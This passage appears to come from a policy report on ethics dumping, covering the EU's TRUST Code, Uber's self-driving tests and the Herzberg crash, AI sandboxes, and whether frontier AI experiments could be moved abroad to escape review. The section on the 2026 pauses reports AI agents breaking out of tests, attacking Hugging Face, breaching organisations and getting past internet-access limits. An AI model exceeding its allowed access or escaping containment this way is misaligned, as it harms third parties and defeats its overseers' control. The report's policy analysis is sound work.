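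| Respect, Article 10 | Get approval from a local ethics committee, even if one at home has already agreed | Pfizer's trial in Kano |
| Care, Article 12 | Adapt the consent process so that people really understand the study | The HPV vaccine project in India |
| Care, Article 13 | Agree with local partners on a way for participants to complain | The heart drug trial in Hyderabad |
| Honesty, Article 21 | Never treat illiteracy or a language barrier as an excuse for hiding information | Pfizer's trial in Kano |

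Under Article 14, the one most relevant to ethics dumping, researchers should not carry out a study in a poorer country if a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict it. They may make an exception because of local conditions, for instance to study a disease that rich countries don't have, but under the "comply or explain" rule, local stakeholders must agree to the exception and the researchers must justify it publicly.

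The partners argued a good deal over whether this article should ban all research that rich countries prohibit or allow justified exceptions. The compromise is sensible, since a complete ban could have prevented useful studies of diseases such as Ebola. But the Code doesn't specify who decides whether an explanation is good enough. The Bandim researchers, for example, defended their hepatitis B trial publicly and at length, and they had the local ethics committee's approval. A determined researcher could probably find a local stakeholder to agree to almost any study.

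### What "mandatory" means in practice

According to TRUST, Wolfgang Burtscher, then a deputy director-general at the Commission, announced on 29 June 2018 that the Code would be a reference document "to be consulted and applied by all relevant research projects". The Commission adopted it that August. Chatfield (2018), in *Global efforts are required to eradicate ethics dumping*, called it a "mandatory reference document" for applicants. On its guidance page, *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings*, Oxford University goes a little further, telling researchers they must demonstrate that they will abide by it.

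The TRUST Code is not a law, however, and the only code named in the current Horizon Europe regulation is the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which is mainly about honest and reliable science. Researchers encounter the TRUST Code through the guidance for applicants, the questions that ethics experts ask, and the grant agreement. If the Dutch university promises in its self-assessment to follow the Code in Mali, the Commission can hold it to that promise. But villagers in Mali can't sue the university under the Code, and TRUST doesn't send inspectors to visit them.

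Ron Iphofen, who advised the Commission on research ethics, predicted in 2018 that reviewers would be suspicious if a proposal for work in a poorer country did not mention the Code. He may well have been right, but applicants quickly learn which sentences reviewers expect. Reviewers would learn more by asking how a project will carry out two or three of the Code's articles, for example, who will receive complaints and in what language.

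### Medicines law

A company that wants to sell a drug in the EU must show regulators its trial results, including those from abroad. EU law requires those foreign trials to have followed ethical principles equivalent to the EU's own. Regulation 536/2014, which governs clinical trials within the EU, sets a similar condition when a sponsor cites a foreign trial to support a new one there. The foreign trial must have protected participants' rights and safety to an equivalent standard and produced reliable data.

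In 2012 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the EU, published a reflection paper on how to apply these standards. The paper discusses consent, local ethics review, the use of placebos and access to treatment after a trial. It encourages regulators to identify ethically sensitive trials early and inspect them where necessary.

Regulators have sometimes imposed heavy penalties for misconduct in foreign trials. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, a contract research organisation in Hyderabad, had manipulated volunteers' heart tracings. The following year, on the EMA's recommendation, the Commission ordered the suspension of around 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines that relied on the firm's studies. This gives companies reason to be careful when they hire contractors abroad, but the case involved falsified records, which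 are easier to prove than poor consent or an unfair choice of comparison group.

As in the United States, regulators may learn of a foreign trial too late to protect its participants, or never learn of it. The law also does not require a company to show that a European ethics committee would have approved the same trial.

### Objections to the Code

Perhaps the most obvious objection to the Code is that it is voluntary in effect. Researchers who don't want EU money can ignore it, and those who do can make promises that nobody checks. Schroeder argues that funders are well placed to prevent ethics dumping because researchers have to accept their conditions, "setting the tone with carrots rather than sticks". This is a good reply for grants, because a university that depends on Horizon money will not want to lose it over one trial. But it doesn't apply to companies and wealthy foundations that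 don't need a grant.

A genetics project in China showed that approval at the start of a study is also not enough. In the 1990s a team from an American university collected blood and DNA from farmers in Anhui province. Cook and colleagues report that the team had permission for 2,000 people in its asthma study but recruited 16,686. It also cut the agreed payment for travel and lost work from $10 a day to between $1.50 and $3. American investigators found serious violations but took no action, on the grounds that nobody had been harmed. TRUST produced a self-appraisal tool to help institutions in poorer countries follow up on studies after approval. The tool may help an honest team, but it probably would not have stopped the one in Anhui.

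Another objection is that the Code is paternalistic, because if a Ugandan committee wants a trial for Ugandan patients, it shouldn't matter what a European country would allow. In the Code's defence, people from poorer countries helped to write it, Article 8 warns against imposing foreign values, and Article 14 permits exceptions with local agreement. The Code also strengthens local committees by telling European researchers to respect their decisions. I expect many committees would welcome that.

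The reply is less convincing for the Horizon regulation, which makes no exception for local conditions and holds research in Uganda to what a Member State would allow.

The Code may also burden the partners it is meant to help. Consulting a community, reporting results back to it and setting up a complaints procedure take time, and a small clinic may not have the staff. European teams might then choose better-equipped partners in South Africa or stay at home. The Code partly addresses this problem. Article 7 requires fair pay for local support such as interpreters, and under Article 16 researchers should work out beforehand whether a project will take nurses or laboratory staff away from other work. TRUST also built an online tool that helps institutions without specialist lawyers negotiate research contracts. Horizon grants can pay partners in many poorer countries directly, so a well-planned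 budget can cover much of the extra work. The people who wrote the Code accept that it can't by itself make up for the lack of money for ethics committees.

Some researchers wanted a longer code with more detailed instructions for people early in their careers. The drafters replied that the right process differs from place to place. Article 1, for instance, requires research to be locally relevant but lets the partners decide together how to establish this. The drafters put examples and training materials online, where they can update them. Short rules are easier for participants to read and use, but it is harder to prove that someone has broken them. External reviewers weakened the text slightly by asking for the words "wherever possible" in three articles, including the one on local ethics review.

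### Is there evidence that these measures work?

The public evidence is mostly about who has adopted the Code. TRUST lists more than 20 main adopters, including the Dutch and Estonian research councils, the publisher SAGE and the University of Cape Town. Nature Portfolio, whose flagship journal published the San genomes in 2010, adopted the Code in 2022. Several adopters, such as the University of Central Lancashire, had helped write it.

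Adoption of the Code shows that institutions approve of it, but doesn't show that they treat participants better. TRUST's list doesn't identify any project that a funder refused, changed or stopped because of the Code. The Commission must make its ethics procedures transparent but keep their content confidential, so outsiders can't easily check individual decisions.

Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. If the Commission rejected only two proposals in a year for ethics dumping, the rules might have deterred other bad proposals, or reviewers might have missed some. It would be more useful to know how often experts demanded changes to work outside the EU, what they asked for, and whether anyone later checked that the changes were made. Independent researchers could also interview participants in EU-funded studies, and in similar studies with other funders, from before and after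 2018. If more people in the later EU-funded studies understood what they had joined and knew where to complain, and the other studies showed no such improvement, that would be good evidence that the rules had helped.

The EU's reach is limited. Businesses paid for about 57% of research and development in the EU in 2016, and governments for about 31%. Most company trials don't depend on a Horizon grant, and no drug company appears on TRUST's list of main adopters of the Code, even though five commented on the draft. The most important exception is probably the European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership, which funds trials in sub-Saharan Africa with EU support and has required applicants to comply with the Code since August 2018.

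Rules attached to public money can fail in other countries too. Cook and colleagues report that American regulators said they could not act on complaints about the cervical screening trials in Dindigul and Osmanabad because a private foundation had paid for the trials.

The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau exposed the same gap in Europe. Horizon did not fund the trial, so the Danish university involved did not have to confirm to the EU that any Member State would have allowed it. Medicines law would not have filled the gap, because the researchers were not seeking approval to sell a new vaccine.

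## Has the testing of AI systems already been moved to places with lighter rules?

In December 2016 Uber moved self-driving cars from California to Arizona after refusing to apply for a test permit. Fifteen months later, one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The move is probably the best-documented case of a developer taking AI tests away from stricter rules, although it happened inside one country and Uber had already begun testing in Arizona. Writers on AI ethics also give examples from elections in Nigeria and Kenya, but these are much less certain. In Europe, the concern is that developers will choose the most lenient national test scheme for AI, but this is still a prediction.

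### Uber's permit dispute with California

California has required permits for testing self-driving cars on public roads since 2014, even with a person at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the main requirements in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The company must train its operators, test the cars under controlled conditions first, and report any crashes, and it may not charge passengers. It must also report each year how often the automation disengaged, meaning that the operator took over or the system switched itself off.

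Uber began a self-driving pilot in San Francisco in mid-December 2016 without a permit. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that its cars could not do this, so the rules did not apply to them. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which needed no permit, and denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole. Uber had been making the same argument to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles since September, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*.

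The comparison with Tesla had some merit, but if monitoring exempted a car from the permit, as Uber argued, hardly any test car would have needed one. Nearly every company testing a self-driving car at the time had someone in the driver's seat to monitor the car.

The pilot lasted a week. One car drove through a red light, and the software reportedly failed to recognise stoplights on several other occasions (KQED, *Now, Was That So Hard?*, 2017). On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, 2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California for "more bureaucracy and more regulation".

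### Did Uber move because of the rules?

The timing is strong evidence that California's rules caused Uber to move these cars. But Kokalitcheva noted in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (2016) that Uber might have been planning to test in Arizona anyway, and the company declined to say. Emails released later support this possibility. The Phoenix television station 12 News reported that in August 2016, four months before the dispute became public, an Uber executive told Ducey's office that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend.

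Arizona had been trying to attract Uber for some time. In August 2015, Governor Ducey signed an order that allowed self-driving tests and required no reports from developers. Emails show his staff arranging meetings for Uber and posting publicity the company suggested, according to ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*. The governor's office rejected a claim in the Guardian that the 2016 tests had been secret, and pointed out that newspapers were already writing about self-driving cars on Arizona's roads.

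California was willing to let Uber test, and in March 2017 it gave the company a permit for two cars and approved 48 people as backup drivers. Uber was the 26th company to get a permit, so the requirements could be met. Uber's decision to move testing out of California therefore looks like regulatory arbitrage, but it is a poor example of ethics dumping, because Uber could have done most of the same testing in the state if it had applied for a permit.

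Arizona did let Uber carry paying passengers, which California's permit did not, and Uber began doing so in a Phoenix suburb in February 2017. Uber also didn't have to report how well its cars were working, as it would have in California. Ducey's committee on self-driving cars had met only once, in August 2016. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were failing to meet a target of 13 miles between driver interventions, while those of its rival Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles, according to 12 News. Any difference in the difficulty of their roads could hardly explain such a large gap.

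### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. There was no crosswalk at that point. An Uber Volvo in autonomous mode approached at 45 miles per hour, the speed limit.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. After it changed its classification, it also did not use her earlier positions to predict her path.

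About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to brake hard in an emergency only if braking could prevent the crash altogether. If braking could only reduce the force of the impact, the system left the decision to the operator. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

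Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber could check on its operators through in-car video, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The danger was predictable, because people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine drive for hours without a problem.

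### Who was responsible?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and supervision of operators. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly made because drugs had impaired her judgement, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing.

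Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

It is unclear whether California's rules would have saved Herzberg. They required a trained operator to monitor the car, but Vasquez had completed her training and was supposed to be monitoring it. The NTSB's list of California's conditions does not include a second operator or a working emergency brake. Uber also held a California permit at the time of the crash, and afterwards it suspended road tests both there and in Arizona. A similar crash could probably have happened in San Francisco.

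California's reporting rule might still have helped, since a company that has to disclose frequent disengagements has a reason to fix their causes or put fewer cars on the road. A better safeguard would have been a reviewer who asked Uber, before the tests, how it would handle an operator who stopped watching. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit a plan for this and have a group of experts assess it before granting a permit.

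Uber fixed several of the faults within months. It let the car brake even when braking could only soften a crash, and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the accident with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran the simulation itself, but the result suggests that the company could have made the tests much safer without a scientific breakthrough.

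Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test and, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, had no chance to ask about the risks and refuse. Consent can't protect bystanders, so they depend even more than trial volunteers do on someone outside the company reviewing the plan.

### What the states did next

Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days after the crash, although the company had already stopped them. He did not change the rules for other developers. The NTSB compared three states' rules for test cars with an operator inside:

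| State | At the time of the crash | In November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permit required | Permit required |
| Pennsylvania | No state guidance on testing | Voluntary permit, obtained by all six developers testing there |
| Arizona | No permit | No permit |

An Arizona order issued shortly before the crash required companies running cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing, for example, that a car could reach a safe state if its system failed. The transport department had no process for checking this. In 2021 the state wrote much of the order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The law also covers accident reporting, and only one legislator voted against it, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*.

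California told Uber that its permit would expire at the end of March 2018 and that any new application would have to address the investigations into the crash, according to the Associated Press' *Uber gives up autonomous vehicle testing rights in Calif* (2018). Uber did not renew the permit. It received a new one in February 2020 but had no immediate plans to use it for autonomous driving, SiliconANGLE (2020) reported. Stricter rules did not drive all developers out of California, which had issued 62 permits for tests with an operator by January 2019.

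Pennsylvania's experience is perhaps the most encouraging. Officials there told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced their new guidance, under which they ask developers how they will deal with tired or inattentive operators. Permits are voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and each had to provide more information before getting approval. The state's transport department thinks they value the permit as an endorsement. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. Like drug companies that want data a strict regulator will accept, some AI developers may seek review because it makes them look trustworthy.

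These states could differ so much because the federal government had set no safety standard for self-driving systems. The national road safety agency only invited developers to report on their own safety, and just 16 had done so by late 2019. Jennifer Homendy, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, blamed both the federal government and Arizona for failing to regulate the tests, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

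### How writers on AI ethics use "ethics dumping"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the term "ethics dumping" to digital technology in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), a short article on how organisations avoid acting ethically. His definition is close to the European Commission's but adds that the organisation then imports the results.

Importing the results is easier for software than for medicine. A company could photograph 100,000 people without their consent in a country with no privacy law, train a face recognition system on the pictures, and sell the system in Germany. A German customer couldn't tell from the product how the company got the photographs, but a drug company has to show European regulators its foreign trial data. Floridi therefore suggests certifying the ethical origins of digital products, which would give customers some of the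 information that a drug regulator demands. He defines the problem but does not measure how common it is.

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue in *Decolonial AI* (2020) that technology companies sometimes test systems on people in poorer countries before using them in richer ones. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook data. They say it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. They say the company chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker, and call this a clear example of ethics dumping.

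Britain did have stricter rules, since neither Nigeria nor Kenya had general data protection rules until 2019. The rest of the claim is harder to support. Kenya's August 2017 election came more than a year after Britain's referendum on leaving the EU and nine months after Donald Trump's first election, so Cambridge Analytica's work on it can't have been a rehearsal for either. The company said it had also worked on Kenya's 2013 election, which would fit the claim better. Nigeria's election came before the referendum and Trump's election, but the company had already worked on American campaigns in 2014.

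The company may also have used little AI in Africa. Former employees said that in Nigeria its staff handled hacked private information about Muhammadu Buhari, the opposition candidate who went on to win, and that the campaign spread a violent video meant to frighten voters. Neither would have required an advanced algorithm. Much of the evidence about Kenya comes from an executive whom Channel 4 News secretly filmed boasting about the company's role, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator concluded that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available technology.

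There is little public evidence that Cambridge Analytica chose Nigeria and Kenya as testing grounds because of their laws. Politicians and their supporters in both countries wanted to hire it, which is enough to explain why it went there. It may well have wronged Nigerian and Kenyan voters, who had no idea what it was doing.

Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, is a better-documented example of poor consent. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that the company behind it had recruited many of its first half a million users in poorer countries, often with offers of cash or cryptocurrency, and had used their scans to improve its software. Some users did not understand what they were giving away. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and in 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. But the company also scanned people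 in Germany and Spain, where privacy law is stricter, so it is unclear whether lighter rules influenced its choice of countries.

### An AI trial in Kenya with local approval

Testing an AI system in a poorer country can also be a good idea. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician makes the decisions. Korom and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. After a Kenyan ethics committee approved the study, they randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool.

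Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better at follow-up, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The reviewers judged errors from what clinicians had written, so the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

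These weaknesses do not make the study ethics dumping. Patients in the comparison group received the clinics' ordinary care, and researchers did not withhold a treatment they knew worked. A Kenyan organisation helped design the tool for its own clinics and could keep using it there if it worked. An American ethics committee would probably have accepted a similar study in American clinics, and there is no sign that OpenAI went to Nairobi because one had refused.

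### Do developers choose among Europe's AI test schemes?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each Member State to set up an AI regulatory sandbox, where a company can develop or test a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, based on an idea the government's chief scientist had borrowed from drug trials.

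Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that developers could engage in "sandbox arbitrage" if national authorities interpret the Act differently. For example, suppose a Spanish company makes software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Spanish authority asks the company to check for bias by sex, age and ethnic origin, but another country's authority asks only for a check by sex. The company could go to the second country, follow the easier advice, and sell the software across the EU.

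This is a prediction, and Ahern does not report any company choosing one country's sandbox over another's because it was more lenient. She examined the laws and Member States' preparations up to June 2025, when many of the sandboxes did not yet exist. The Act originally gave Member States until 2 August 2026 to have them running, so there has been little time for evidence to appear.

Developers may also have less to gain than Uber did. An AI Act sandbox can't exempt a company from the law, and completing one does not create a presumption that the product complies. Taking part is voluntary, and a company worried about revealing trade secrets may prefer to follow published technical standards instead. But the Act protects participants from fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, which makes lenient guidance more valuable to them.

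There is better evidence that governments compete for developers. Ahern says that some Member States moved early partly to attract AI businesses. In the United States, a presentation by the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025) lists the state's "regulatory environment" among its attractions for self-driving cars, along with its climate, roads and proving grounds. Officials evidently think light rules matter, but they may overestimate the effect, since companies also like to test in dry weather.

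Research on financial sandboxes doesn't settle the question either. Ahern cites studies in which investment in financial technology rose when a country introduced a sandbox. This could mean that companies moved there or local companies found it easier to raise money. To detect sandbox arbitrage in AI, researchers would need to know where each applicant is based, which other authorities it approached, and what those authorities told it. If many companies left a sandbox after receiving strict advice and then joined a more lenient one, that would be good evidence of arbitrage.

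## Could frontier AI experiments be moved to wherever review is weakest?

Most frontier AI experiments would be easier to move abroad than drug trials, because the researchers can stay at home and rent computers in another country. Very large training runs are harder to move, since few places have enough chips and power. So far developers have had little reason to move experiments abroad, because hardly any government requires permission before they begin.

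### Does any country require permission first?

Drug law controls testing a drug in people separately from selling it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, draw a similar distinction between developing a powerful AI model and releasing it widely. A government could require a licence for release, and possibly another for development. They argue that a release licence alone might be inadequate because thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and hired testers already use it by then, and some developers may never release theirs. Other dangerous research already needs permission. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins.

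The EU does not require a licence to develop AI. A company that plans to sell a model must notify the European Commission if training will take more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and for some high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, an authority must approve the test plan. A laboratory test of whether a general model can break into computers would not normally need this approval.

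The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The lawyer Jonathan Tam counts it among the administration's voluntary safeguards (*United States*). State laws mostly concern transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

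Congress is considering stricter rules, but most of them concern the release of a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one draft bill. Anthropic has written a narrower one, under which the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026).

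Two other bills would apply earlier in development. Representative Lori Trahan is revising her FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Ban Superintelligence Act would go furthest, requiring developers to get a permit from a new federal department to work on "advanced" AI. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years (Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The permit would be the closest American counterpart to the review of a drug trial. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

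Britain had also refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) reviewed its policy in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill so that it could learn how AI incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow later (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators disagree about how much power this would give ministers. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that they could inspect developers and make them test their models. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, complains in *Cyber security* that the clause only lets the government gather information after an incident. Neither describes a duty to get permission before an experiment. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since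 called for international agreement on AI safety, but for now he is asking companies to be transparent (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

China probably comes closest to prior review. Its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* (2023) require organisations that do ethically sensitive research, including AI research, to get an ethics committee's approval before they start. Some projects, such as those developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety is at risk, need a second review by outside experts. But the first committee usually belongs to the organisation doing the research, and there is little public evidence of how committees treat large training runs. The better-known rules on generative AI require a security assessment, but only for products that a company offers to the public.

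### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

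Both companies then stopped some of their own work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access, and the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It also withdrew its next model because of alignment failures (the model did not reliably behave as intended), according to the law firm TLT (2026).

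Political pressure may have influenced these decisions, but no regulator had refused permission, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A company has no reason to move a training run to Malaysia if it paused the run voluntarily and can restart it at home. Nobody seems to have left in 2026, but this is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do if a government told them to stop. There is also no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic had moved the failed tests to escape review.

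A court case might soon provide better evidence. TLT reports that Florida has asked for restrictions on OpenAI's future model development in a lawsuit over child safety. If Florida wins, OpenAI may face a binding limit on its development that it did not choose.

### Large training runs need chips and power

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that a Biden-era executive order, since revoked, used this figure to decide which models to cover. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and might average 40% of that in a long run. The developer would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would use roughly 45 megawatts of electricity, about what 35,000 American homes use.

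A few sites are much larger than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Building on that scale usually takes a year or more, so a developer facing a six-month review would save no time by starting a new site abroad. It would have to own or rent an existing one.

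Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, which had about ten times as much as China in 2025, according to figures cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). If a European government refused a training run, the developer could look for capacity in America, which has no licence requirement. An American developer would have fewer alternatives if Congress passed a law like the Ban Superintelligence Act.

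Developers may also build abroad for reasons unrelated to safety review. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring. If a company builds in Brazil because residents of an American county object to the noise and electricity demand, it is offshoring its training. It may also be avoiding local planning rules, but that is weak evidence that it would try to avoid a safety reviewer.

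The size of these runs also makes them easier to notice. Caputo points out that regulators can identify who is training the largest models by tracking chips and energy. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Caputo warned in early 2025 that this advantage could fade. Developers had relied on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but were starting to get better results from other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers. If progress depends less on a few enormous runs, more companies can do advanced work and regulators will find it harder to monitor. His warning is still relevant, though the newer methods can be expensive too. The run that OpenAI delayed in August used reinforcement learning rather than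 pretraining.

### Smaller experiments are much easier to move

Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training it. For example, suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called its weights) and each takes up one byte. The file is about a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection could copy it to another country in less than 15 minutes. Two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, would have enough memory to run it. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, the training run and a one-week test compare as follows:

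| | Training run | Test of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 for 90 days | 16 for a week |
| Power | About 45 megawatts | About 25 kilowatts |
| Rent | About $140 million | About $5,400 |

A test with hundreds of agents working at once would cost more, but still only a tiny fraction of what the training run costs. Researchers could use this set-up to test whether a model can find serious flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon.

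The main obstacle to moving such a test is the risk of theft. A frontier model is valuable, and a developer may not trust an unfamiliar data centre to protect it. When Meta gave researchers limited access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the weights online within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. The developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and let a partner abroad test it over the internet. But the computing would then happen at home, so a home regulator could still claim authority over it.

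A small test is also easy to hide. A company that wanted to avoid review could run it on its own servers without telling anyone, which would be simpler than going abroad. For these experiments, whistleblowers and inspections may matter more than differences in review between countries.

Trials of agents on live networks are different because the agents deal with real websites and other people's computers. The chips could be in Norway, the researchers in San Francisco and the computers that the agents contact in Brazil. The developer might avoid a Norwegian reviewer by moving the chips to Malaysia, but the Brazilian computers would be just as exposed. Many countries also outlaw breaking into computers, wherever the attack comes from. A contained test can turn into a live trial by accident, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

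Researchers can run any of these experiments remotely while technicians look after the machines. Yom-Tov and Ofran found that the locations of clinical trials shifted after 2018, but their authors' locations did not. A drug trial still needs doctors and nurses with the patients, so an AI developer should find it easier to separate its staff from its experiment.

### A developer refused at home rents chips abroad

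Suppose country A requires permission for training runs that use more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer there wants to train a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The reviewers worry that the model could get onto the internet during training, so they refuse permission until the developer has spent six months testing its safeguards.

The developer rents 32,000 chips from a data centre company in country B, which has no review, and uploads its code and training data. Its researchers start and monitor the run from country A and download the finished weights three months later, without travelling or moving any chips across a border.

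This would be regulatory arbitrage and would also fit the broad definition of ethics dumping, because the developer did abroad what reviewers at home had refused on safety grounds. It would be easier to prove than most cases in medicine, where often no refusal is on record. The developer would also have broken country A's law if the rule covered all its developers wherever they trained, rather than only training runs on its own soil.

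Chinese companies have done something similar to get round American trade restrictions. In October 2023 the United States banned the export of advanced AI chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies could not buy the chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. It is unclear from import figures how much of this was for renting, because smugglers probably took some of the chips to China. Although the companies were avoiding a trade restriction rather than a safety review, their experience shows that a developer can use chips in one country while its staff work in another.

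In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that controls such exports, issued a rule intended to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use the controlled chips, including chips already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Their operators now need American permission to give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

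The Vanguard USA reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete the developer's training run, so any frontier run would exceed the limit, but the one-week test on 16 chips would not.

However, the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of the experiment's purpose. An American developer refused permission at home could still rent chips in Malaysia. The rule requires licences for new shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but excludes users headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removes the special export category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

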